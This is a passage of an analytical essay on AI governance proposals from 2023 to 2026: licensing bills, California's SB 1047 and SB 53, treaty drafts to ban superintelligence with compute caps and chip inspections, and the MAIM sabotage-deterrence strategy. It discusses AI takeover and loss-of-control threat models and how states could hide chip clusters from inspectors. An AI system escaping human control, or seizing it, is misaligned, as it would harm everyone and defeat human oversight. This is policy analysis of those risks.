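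Will Duffield of the libertarian Cato Institute called the permits "abjectly unconstitutional" prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get permission before speaking. Some American courts have treated source code as protected speech, which gives the objection some legal basis, but it is less clear that a trained model's weights qualify. By July the Center had more modest aims, and in *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024) it asked Congress for cybersecurity standards, emergency planning and whistleblower protections.

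### California's SB 1047

Chilson said in the same article that a second bill, California's SB 1047, could have a "similarly authoritarian effect". State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024 with the support of the Center for AI Safety. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold above which President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report their training runs. A later version covered only models that also cost more than $100 million to train.

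Developers of these models would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down while they controlled it, hire outside auditors and protect whistleblowers. They could not have released a model that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. They would not have needed a license. Early drafts created a state office to oversee the rules, but the legislature removed the office in August.

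Chilson wrote that developers would have to prove in advance that their product could never cause critical damage. The final text required them to take reasonable care, a common standard in American law. *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reported claims that the bill would ban open-source AI, or even all AI, and concluded that people had misrepresented it. Some early criticism was sound, however, because the first drafts did not say clearly when someone who modified another company's model became responsible for it. The legislature later added a rule for such cases.

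Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that regulating only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. These are fair criticisms of any compute threshold, but they support a broader law than SB 1047, and most of the bill's opponents wanted a narrower one or none.

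A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. It keeps the earlier bill's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP but drops the duty to withhold a dangerous model.

| Proposal | Main threshold | What it would require | Maximum penalty | Outcome |
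|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gladstone report | Example cap just above GPT-4 | No training above the cap; permission for large models below it | Possible jail for publishing weights | Recommendation only |
| Model bill | 10²⁴ FLOP for registration | Permits for high-concern systems | 25 years in prison | No sponsor in Congress |
| SB 1047 | 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million | Safety plan, audits, ability to shut down | Civil penalties | Veto, 2024 |
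| SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Published safety plan, incident reports | $1 million per violation | Law, 2025 |

A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI accepts many of the criticisms of SB 1047 and of New York's similar RAISE Act, but argues that both are much better than the average AI bill and that if they fail, legislators will probably pass a worse bill or none.

Chilson attributed both bills to long-termism, which he said treats any risk of extinction as infinitely bad. But both bills can be justified without that premise, because a cyberattack or an engineered epidemic could kill people alive today, and states already license explosives and aircraft, which pose much smaller dangers.

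### Who would control the most capable AI

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, made the fullest case against licensing in his July 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He argued that if AI is as powerful as its regulators fear, a law that lets only approved companies and governments hold complete models would give them an enormous advantage over the public, who would get a restricted product. Howard wanted governments to regulate harmful uses of AI instead of its development, and expected society to defend itself better if many people could study the technology.

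Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that a licensing regime would entrench existing monopolies because only some companies could cope with it. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, answered that rules for frontier models burden the companies with the most resources and spare start-ups that build less dangerous systems.

Levine's answer works for a start-up that intends to stay small, but not for one that hopes to catch up with OpenAI. If permits cost $5 million in staff and delay, they add 10 percent to the price of a $50 million training run but only 0.5 percent to a $1 billion run. The model bill's attention to reputation adds to the problem, and even Mowshowitz thought it could be used to refuse Elon Musk a permit or to lock out newcomers. He saw no easy way around this, because companies will find loopholes in rigid rules and officials can abuse flexible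 ones.

The companies' behavior gives mixed evidence. Altman asked for licenses in 2023, but Jack Clark of Anthropic opposed them that June because they looked "like picking winners". OpenAI, Google and Meta all objected to SB 1047, which they would have been unlikely to do if they had expected it to protect them from competition. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), by June 2026 Anthropic wanted a system like aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment, while OpenAI proposed an evaluator without that power.

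Howard's warning about states is harder to dismiss than the one about monopolies. The best reply is that publishing the weights of a dangerous model gives it to terrorists as well as to citizens, and nobody can undo the release. That reply leaves open whether the approved holders will behave well, so a society might have to choose between two dangers. Which is worse depends on whether AI makes attack easier than defense.

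Governments can also acquire the power without a licensing law. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) thought full licensing would almost certainly need new legislation, but they listed export controls among the existing powers that could partly substitute for it. The Center for American Progress (2026) reported in August that the Trump administration had completed a "voluntary framework" for the most capable models and declined to publish it. The center argued that the framework was voluntary in name only, since the administration had already used export controls against Anthropic. A statute with published criteria and a right of appeal would leave officials less room for favoritism than a secret arrangement does. The model bill provided for appeals, but its criteria were too vague to offer much protection.

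### Open Philanthropy's fellows and the interests of its critics

Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy had helped create with nearly $3 million. Three senators who led work on AI legislation had Horizon fellows working on AI or biosecurity. Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing bill, had a Horizon fellow who came directly from OpenAI.

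The critics saw a conflict of interest. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who provides most of Open Philanthropy's money, had invested in Anthropic, and his foundation had given OpenAI $30 million. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy, is married to Anthropic's president. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, said fellows should not draft laws that might benefit their backers.

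Levine called the idea that money motivated the funder or its grantees "misguided", and said Open Philanthropy was not actively involved in choosing or placing fellows. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to charity. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the program pursued no particular policy and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI. He and Levine also pointed out that other groups pay for congressional fellows. But according to an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 that Politico found, the program would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, although it did not require any particular worldview.

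Moskovitz's promise largely answers the charge that he is motivated by greed, but it doesn't address his influence. A donor who sincerely fears extinction can shift a legislature's priorities as much as one who wants a profit, and voters elected neither. David Skaggs, a former congressman, asked for full disclosure of where the fellows came from. That is a reasonable remedy, and it doesn't depend on whether the donor is right about AI.

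Some opponents of AI regulation also have a financial interest in the outcome. Marc Andreessen, one of the most prominent, runs a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, and he sits on the board of Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models. His firm campaigned against SB 1047. In a 2023 essay, he compared AI safety campaigners to the Baptists who supported Prohibition, and executives who want protection from competitors to the bootleggers who profited from it. A law restricting open models would have cost his portfolio companies money, which is a reason to check his claims about the harm it would do, just as Moskovitz's shares are a reason to check his grantees' claims.

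### The TESCREAL argument

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres traced the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) to a family of ideologies. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and long-termism. Gebru and Torres argued that these movements share members, donors and a vision of a radically improved humanity inherited from twentieth-century eugenics. They thought this ancestry helped explain why believers accept harm to marginalized people now for the sake of a promised utopia.

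Some evidence supports the connection. Bostrom was a leading transhumanist before he wrote about long-termism, and his 2002 list of existential risks includes "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children. Several of the movements also share many donors.

Critics object to grouping these ideologies under one label. In 2023, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh compared an earlier version of the argument to a conspiracy theory and said it left out the many transhumanists on the political left. Ozy Brennan argued in the magazine Asterisk that the label groups together people who disagree about nearly everything important.

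Andreessen and Yudkowsky both belong in the bundle, yet Andreessen wants AI development to accelerate and Yudkowsky would bomb data centers to stop it. If the same ideology can produce both positions, a legislator can't use its history to decide which to reject. Gebru and Torres advise people to stop trying to build general intelligence and instead make well-defined systems that engineers can test. On whether to build general intelligence, they are much closer to Yudkowsky than to Andreessen, though for different reasons.

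### Two criticisms from nearer home

Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture and wants a halt to progress toward general intelligence, accused others in AI safety of hiding their beliefs. In a forum post, Leahy and his co-author, Gabe, said they had met many people who privately thought this progress should stop but publicly supported only what seemed feasible. Their main example was the Responsible Scaling Policy, a company's promise to add safeguards as its models become more capable. They called this concealment lying and said it made the few who openly asked for a halt look like extremists.

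A commenter replied that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15, as long as she doesn't hide her preference when asked. Another wondered whether most people at Open Philanthropy and the AI companies wanted a halt. If they don't, they disagree with Leahy and he is wrong to think they are being deceitful.

The minimum wage example answers the charge of lying, but people who keep their real aim quiet still risk losing trust. A legislator who hears that licensing is a moderate measure may want to know whether its supporters would stop there. If she later learns that many of them hoped for a halt, she has some reason to believe Chilson when he describes a mild bill as the start of a severe one. In *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon fellowship and EA*, a forum member cited Holly Elmore's claim that many effective altruist institutions avoided funding public campaigns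 for a pause because these could reduce their influence.

In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, published by Palladium magazine, Landau-Taylor (2025) doubts that slowing AI would help at all. He thinks the danger justifies technical research, but sees no reason to expect general intelligence soon. His main evidence is that the movement's past warnings of all-powerful AI persuaded entrepreneurs to build it. Yudkowsky's institute introduced the founder of DeepMind to its first investor, and OpenAI's founders took inspiration from Yudkowsky's arguments and from a Future of Life Institute conference.

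Landau-Taylor expects the same thing to happen with governments. He argues that an American government that believed the warnings would fund AI for military purposes and hire the same researchers, rather than regulate it to a halt. He also questions whether a delay would lead to wiser decisions, because he thinks American institutions are getting worse. If they keep declining, the government would be less competent to handle artificial general intelligence in 2032 than in 2027.

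That is a good objection to a delay meant to let governments improve. It is a weaker objection to a delay for alignment research, because a laboratory can make progress while the government around it declines. Landau-Taylor says that supporters of a slowdown cannot explain how it would produce more care, but Yudkowsky's 30-year estimate was such an explanation, whether or not it was right.

History also only partly supports his prediction about the military. The United States built biological weapons for about 25 years, as he would expect, but President Nixon renounced them in 1969. The Soviet Union then signed the treaty that banned them and secretly expanded its own program.

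## Treaties to forbid superintelligence, 2024 to 2025

The treaties against superintelligence that campaigners and researchers drafted in 2024 and 2025 depend heavily on inspection, mainly of computer chips, unlike the biological weapons treaty, which provides for no inspectors and which the Soviet Union secretly broke.

### Four plans

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, an early model from November 2023, borrowed principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. States would ban AI development above one level of computing power, the "Moratorium Threshold", and regulate it above a lower level, the "Danger Threshold".

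In 2024, ControlAI, a campaign group founded by Andrea Miotti, published *A Narrow Path*, a plan to keep anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years. Countries would immediately pass the necessary laws, and international institutions would then stop rivalry between states from undoing them. During the halt, scientists would work out how to build powerful AI that people could control. The group wanted states to agree on these limits because it saw dangers in one party imposing them on the rest, for example through a pivotal act.

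In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes stopping development at a much later point. He is most worried about AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and expert-level intelligence. Developers would need government approval before training a system with all three properties, and would be strictly liable for any harm it did, even if they had been careful. He would also cap the computation used to train or run any model.

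In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares called for an international ban on superintelligence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's website offers *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. In November, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft agreement of fifteen articles with almost the same preamble. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain each article and its historical precedents, and describe their numbers as guesses that negotiators would have to revise.

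| Plan | Main limits | Who would run it | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | No superintelligence | National governments, then international institutions | At least 20 years |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP to train a model, 10²⁰ FLOP a second to run one | A US agency, then an international one | Until members agree that a higher cap is safe |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | No superintelligence | The states that sign | While "present conditions" last |
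| MIRI draft | 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model, inspection of any cluster above 16 chips | The United States and China | No set end, possibly decades |

Aguirre's training cap is a thousand times higher than MIRI's. The plans also differ over which clusters need supervision. Clusters are usually measured in Nvidia H100s, AI chips that each perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Aguirre would require regular permission from a remote "governor" for clusters that perform 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about a thousand H100s. MIRI would send inspectors to owners of as few as 17 H100s.

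The case for the MIRI draft doesn't depend on the long-termist premise. Scher and colleagues say many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 10 percent, and point out that nuclear regulators take strict precautions against far smaller risks. They add that people who don't fear an AI takeover might support a halt because of mass unemployment or the misuse of AI. Aguirre worries that people now alive will lose control of their governments, their work and possibly their lives.

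### How much training the MIRI draft would allow

The MIRI draft prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must hand over its code and data for review, use only methods on an approved list, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Below 10²² there is no oversight. Companies may keep running models trained before the agreement, but may add no more than 10²³ FLOP of further training. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) still gave these thresholds in May 2026.

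GPT-4's training used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 20 times the cap of 10²⁴. Outside estimates put Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, at 5 × 10²⁶, or 500 times the cap. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that were already above the cap in mid-2025. The agreement would bar anyone from training a replacement for any of them on the same scale.

Critics thought the cap far too low, since none of those models had caused a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the limit should leave a wide margin. They also expect training methods to improve. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a run at the cap would match GPT-4's abilities after

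log 20 / log 3 ≈ 2.7 years

of progress since GPT-4's training, and would match Grok 4's about 5.7 years after Grok 4's. The margin is therefore much smaller than a factor of 500 suggests, though Scher and colleagues don't show why it should be that size and not, say, 50.

The same trend would soon make the chip limit unworkable. To keep the original level of protection, inspectors would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. By MIRI's estimate, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so the limit would cover ordinary home computers after three and a half to five years. These figures support Barnett's 2023 warning that a long pause would need ever stricter enforcement.

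Aguirre's proposal has the same problem. His international agency could lower the cap as methods improved, but if efficiency tripled each year, the cap would have to fall from 10²⁷ to MIRI's 10²⁴ in just over six years. He concedes in a note that if large models improved as quickly as image recognition has, a compute limit "would not be a useful one for very long". LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends that regulators use a threshold only to decide which systems deserve a closer look, and that they update it regularly. This approach works well for a licensing law, but a treaty meant to prevent superintelligence needs a limit that can't be exceeded, so MIRI would also restrict research that makes training more efficient.

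### Finding and inspecting the chips

MIRI chose 16 chips because so small a cluster would take years to reach the cap. Processors spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose they do useful work 40 percent of the time. Sixteen H100s then perform 16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and reach the cap after

10²⁴ / (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about five years. Scher and colleagues estimate two years, because they assume 50 percent use and less precise arithmetic, which the chip performs twice as fast. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few hobbyists would own that many.

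Each member would have 120 days to find every larger cluster on its territory, register it and bring it into a declared facility. Big data centers could stay where they were, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a shared building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Members would give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chip, and would treat a broken chip as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Officials would track new chips from the factory to the data center.

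Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing. They could measure power use, install cameras, or rerun a declared task to see whether it gave the same result. They could also limit the speed of the cables between chips. Training a large model requires much faster connections than running a finished one, so slow cables would let a company serve its customers but not train another large model.

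A government might hide some of its chips. Scher and colleagues think 100,000 chips in one place are easy to find and 10,000 probably are too, but they are unsure about 1,000. The table combines their judgment with the same 40 percent assumption.

| Hidden H100s | How easy to find | Time to reach the cap | Time to equal GPT-4's training | Time to equal Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Difficult | 5 years | 99 years | 2,500 years |
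| 1,000 | Unclear | 29 days | 19 months | 40 years |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 3 days | 58 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | Easy | 7 hours | 6 days | 5 months |

A secret cluster of 1,000 chips could be used to break the rules within a month, and it might never be found. But it would take 40 years to repeat the largest training runs of 2025, so it poses little danger unless training methods keep improving. If they became three times as efficient each year, then after four years the same cluster could produce a model as capable as Grok 4 in about six months.

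Scher and colleagues also rely on spies and informers. Members would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. Any member could ask for a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, and the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. However, every challenge inspection would need the consent of the Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China and decide by consensus. Either country could veto an inspection of its own territory. The other would still have its satellites and spies, and could treat the veto as a sign of guilt.

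Aguirre hopes to avoid most of this intrusion by building the controls into the chips. For example, a station can send a chip a coded message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be less than 150 kilometers away. A chip could also stop working unless it regularly received a new license. Phones already contain similar security features, and Aguirre would require only a few large companies to install the controls. Scher and colleagues also favor such chips, but estimate that versions that can resist government tampering are two to five years away. Until then, inspectors would have to visit the data centers.

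### Forbidding research

The MIRI draft would restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across many scattered computers, and more efficient AI chips. An international office would decide which work could continue under observation and which had to stop. Members would have to prevent anyone from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research, with penalties severe enough to deter it. In a note, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might consider making the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence a crime against humanity.

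American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in some organizations. This surveillance would cover relatively few people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and that a few hundred are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences.

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They see no alternative, because AI improves through both more computation and better methods, and limiting only one would let AI keep improving through the other. They also fear sudden jumps from new methods. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by an estimated factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

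The transformer also shows how hard the rule would be to apply. Its inventors at Google developed it in 2017 to improve machine translation. The draft explicitly encourages research on specific applications, so an official would probably have approved their proposal. To block the next discovery of that kind, the office would have to prohibit much work that looks harmless.

American law offers some precedents, though none is very encouraging. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, certain facts about nuclear weapons are secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, discovers them. Nobody knows whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Until 1996, officials also used arms export rules to restrict encryption. Scher and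 colleagues cite this as a precedent, but programmers spread strong encryption around the world anyway.

Encryption runs on any computer, whereas testing a better training method on a large scale takes many chips. The ban would be useful even if it only slowed progress. If it reduced the yearly gain from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.3, the chip limit would take 15 to 19 years to fall to the level of a home computer, instead of three and a half to five. That is close to the 20 years ControlAI wants.

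### What members could do to a state that refuses

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given before the book's publication, Aaron Scher argued that a treaty had to cover the whole world because superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere. MIRI estimates that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, a developer elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years.

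The main incentive to join is access to chips. Members could buy and use them under supervision, while sales to everyone else would normally be illegal. An outsider would find it very hard to replace the supply chain, because a Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 percent of those chips. Taiwan could not easily sign a treaty that China belonged to, but it already accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the nuclear treaty, under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). If the United States, China and the chip-making countries took part, a few states could probably stay out for years without endangering anyone, as long as smugglers didn't supply them with chips.

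If a state still went ahead, members would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, the draft allows "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military attack. A single member could act on credible evidence, without a vote. It would have to name its targets publicly, stop when the dangerous work stopped and annex no territory. The Executive Council would review the action afterwards, and other members would promise not to retaliate.

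This gives the airstrikes in Yudkowsky's TIME essay a procedure and some limits, but three difficulties remain.

- **The threshold for an attack is low.** The draft presumes that any unauthorized training above its limits aims at superintelligence. A country that trained a model with a tenth of GPT-4's computation would be above the cap, and only the requirement that force be "necessary and proportionate" would protect it.
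- **Leaving gives no protection.** A member may withdraw with 12 months' notice, but must first give up or disable its large clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. It can still be a target afterwards.
- **Outsiders have promised nothing.** Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defense in the UN Charter, which mentions an armed attack, and training a model isn't one. Their precedents, the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's nuclear program and the airstrikes of June 2025, settle the legal question no better than the Osirak raid did. A country that never signed the agreement could lawfully claim to be the victim and fight back.

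The members most able to build superintelligence are also the hardest to punish. The Council can't find the United States or China in violation without that country's own consent, and neither is likely to bomb the other. In practice, each would deter the other by threatening to resume its own development. This can work, as the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles on a similar basis. But it leaves the threat of force directed mainly at weaker countries.

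The two governments would also control how the agreement ended. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success, experts agree that the methods work, and the world has set up a single monitored project to build advanced AI. But both Council members would have to agree to raise the caps, so either could keep the ban in force indefinitely. This should worry long-termists who share Bostrom's view that permanent stagnation is an existential catastrophe.

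Under a milder proposal, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, a pause would begin only when national AI safety institutes find that the risks have become unacceptable. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign and research group, presents it in *New AI Safety Treaty Paper Out*. More governments might sign it because they would give up little at first. Scher and colleagues reject waiting because once someone has trained a dangerous model, inspectors have to control what people do with it as well as who trains the next one, which is much more difficult. Their own draft has the same weakness, since it lets companies keep running existing models. They judged in August 2025 that those models probably couldn't do much to advance AI research by themselves, but that assumption becomes less safe the longer a treaty takes.

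### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Supporters of a treaty nearly always cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties. Far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than could have built them. The IAEA monitors over 700 facilities, using about 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals on equipment and material. Inspection on the scale that MIRI proposes is therefore possible, even between states that distrust one another.

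Aguirre compares AI chips to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and hard to make. He thinks chips are easier to control, because manufacturers can build locks into them. But unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb, the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability falls by two-thirds every year. Nearly every large data center could do both permitted and prohibited work, so inspectors would have to monitor what the chips did as well as count them.

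The nuclear treaty has also failed four times. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and acquired nuclear weapons, and North Korea signed, withdrew and tested a bomb in 2006. The world has survived these failures, but Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence built outside the agreement as dangerous as a large nuclear war. By their standard, each such failure of a treaty against superintelligence would be a disaster. This is largely why they permit military action.

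The nuclear treaty also differs in that it lets five countries keep their weapons while the rest promise not to acquire any. MIRI's agreement would stop the leaders too, which is fairer but harder to negotiate. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would lose its technological lead. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, another of their examples, is a closer comparison because the leading naval powers agreed to scrap dozens of their own large warships. That agreement collapsed in the 1930s, when Japan gave notice and left.

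Whether a government is tempted to cheat on a treaty depends on what it believes about the technology. A nuclear bomb does what its owner wants, so a state can gain by building one secretly. Yudkowsky argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, including its makers, and a government that agreed with him would have no reason to cheat. But a government that expected to control superintelligence would expect to gain more from it than from any bomb. By 1970 every leader knew what had happened to Hiroshima, but nobody has seen a superintelligence, so leaders might sign the same treaty with different ideas of what they were preventing.

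### The October 2025 statement

Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist. The best evidence of wider support is a short statement that the Future of Life Institute organized in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which governments should lift only when there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and keep control of the result, and when the public strongly supports going ahead.

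Tens of thousands of people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former highest-ranking officer in the American military. Few of them have any connection with long-termism, so the demand for a prohibition should not be attributed to long-termists alone.

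The second condition partly addresses the criticism that a small group was making decisions for everyone. Even if every scientist thought superintelligence was safe, the public could refuse it. But the statement doesn't specify who would measure scientific consensus or public support, or how a government should enforce the prohibition. People who agree with its one sentence could disagree about compute caps, research limits and airstrikes. The statement also allows the prohibition to end, so a long-termist who eventually wants superintelligence could sign it without contradiction.

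### The exchange in Persuasion

In a June 2026 article in the online magazine Persuasion, Miotti called for an international prohibition on superintelligence. He argued that a few companies control the supply of advanced chips and that satellites can see the data centers. The Federation of American Scientists, for example, had used freely available images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. He warned that within a few years better methods and smaller chips might make monitoring impossible. To deter outsiders, he listed export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation, but not military force.

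Miotti also noted that no one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This is weak evidence for a treaty, because the non-proliferation treaty came into force 25 years later, and fear of retaliation may explain much of the restraint.

Persuasion then published a reply by a writer with a long career in computing. He supports government standards and wants officials to test and approve the most powerful systems, but he considers runaway superintelligence a fantasy borrowed from science fiction. He argues that intelligence is a subjective judgment, like beauty, so nobody can say when a machine has more of it than a person. He thinks a computer that programs itself is the latest in a long line of tools that translate people's instructions into code. He expects self-improvement to level off, as nearly all processes do.

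His point about measurement is a problem for any law that simply bans "superintelligence". The MIRI draft defines it as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which no inspector could safely test. But the draft's working limits are on numbers of operations and chips, which inspectors can count without defining intelligence. His last argument is weaker, because a process can level off far above human ability. The comparison with older programming tools is also inconclusive, because those tools carry out a design that a person has chosen, while Miotti is worried about systems that choose their own designs.

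Another warning in the reply is that a ban could block AI tools people need to survive other disasters, such as one that designs a vaccine against every dangerous virus. This warning applies more to MIRI's proposal, which would restrict all large training runs, than to Miotti's, which would forbid only superintelligence. The MIRI draft allows exemptions for medicine, so a laboratory that needed a model above the cap to design such a vaccine could apply for one, but either the American or the Chinese government could veto it.

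## Sabotage and resilience as alternatives to a ban, 2025

In spring 2025, two widely read works rejected drastic limits on AI development for opposite reasons. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote the first with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They thought superintelligence was so threatening that rival states would stop each other by force, with or without a treaty. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, wrote the second. They thought AI would behave much like earlier technologies, and that drastic measures would therefore do more harm than good.

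### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that states would keep a promise to halt AI development. Armed forces want some of the abilities that a halt would forbid, such as hacking, and a government that can't check on its rival will suspect it of cheating. *Superintelligence Strategy* instead proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. Every state knows this in advance, so in theory none tries.

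The sabotage would begin quietly and become more severe if the rival carried on:

1. Intelligence agencies spy on the project to learn what it is building and where.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly spoil the training, so that the finished system performs badly.
3. Open cyberattacks disable a data center's cooling or power supply.
4. Physical attacks destroy data centers, though Hendrycks and his co-authors think these are probably unnecessary.
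5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI, which could lead to a general war.

The fourth step resembles the airstrikes in Yudkowsky's TIME essay. But under MAIM, each state acts for itself, without an alliance or a common rule, and may keep developing AI as long as it doesn't try to dominate the others.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. A rival that builds superintelligence might be able to disarm everyone else if it keeps control of it, and puts everyone in danger if it loses control. A government therefore has a motive for sabotage whichever outcome it expects. It also has the means, because large data centers are hard to hide or bury, security at most AI companies is poor, and the supply of chips is easy to interrupt. Hendrycks and Schmidt were more cautious in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of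 Superintelligent AI*, where they wrote that states may soon enter this situation.

None of this relies on long-termism. A leader who never thinks beyond the next election, or the next party congress, can still fear conquest.

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, tried to estimate how likely MAIM is. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published in December 2025, takes the case in which the United States leads and China attacks. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is

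0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25 percent.

These are one researcher's judgments. But he finds much of the strategic logic convincing and still thinks MAIM probably won't happen, so it is hard to call it the existing state of affairs.

### Would the threat work?

A threat of sabotage can deter a state only under four conditions, and critics doubt that any of them holds: its rivals can see what it is doing, both sides know roughly what would trigger sabotage, the threat is believable, and there is time to carry it out.

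Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that the United States and China can't observe each other's AI projects well enough. Either might overlook a real advance, or mistake ordinary work for a bid for dominance and attack without cause. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope the threat of sabotage will give states the leverage to demand inspections. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), calls this circular, because a state would have to threaten sabotage over a line it can't monitor without the inspections.

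Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility is a problem in any race to superintelligence, not one that MAIM creates. They are right, but a policy of attacking threatening projects makes misjudging a rival's progress much more dangerous.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest, as an example, drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation without human researchers. Abecassis objects that AI already does a growing share of this research, so a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. He would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, which outsiders can monitor more easily. This would mean stopping the development of advanced AI altogether, as MIRI's draft treaty later proposed.

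Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never specified the threshold, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. The comparison helps their case only a little, because both governments would know if the grid went down, but it is hard even for a company to measure what share of its research is automated.

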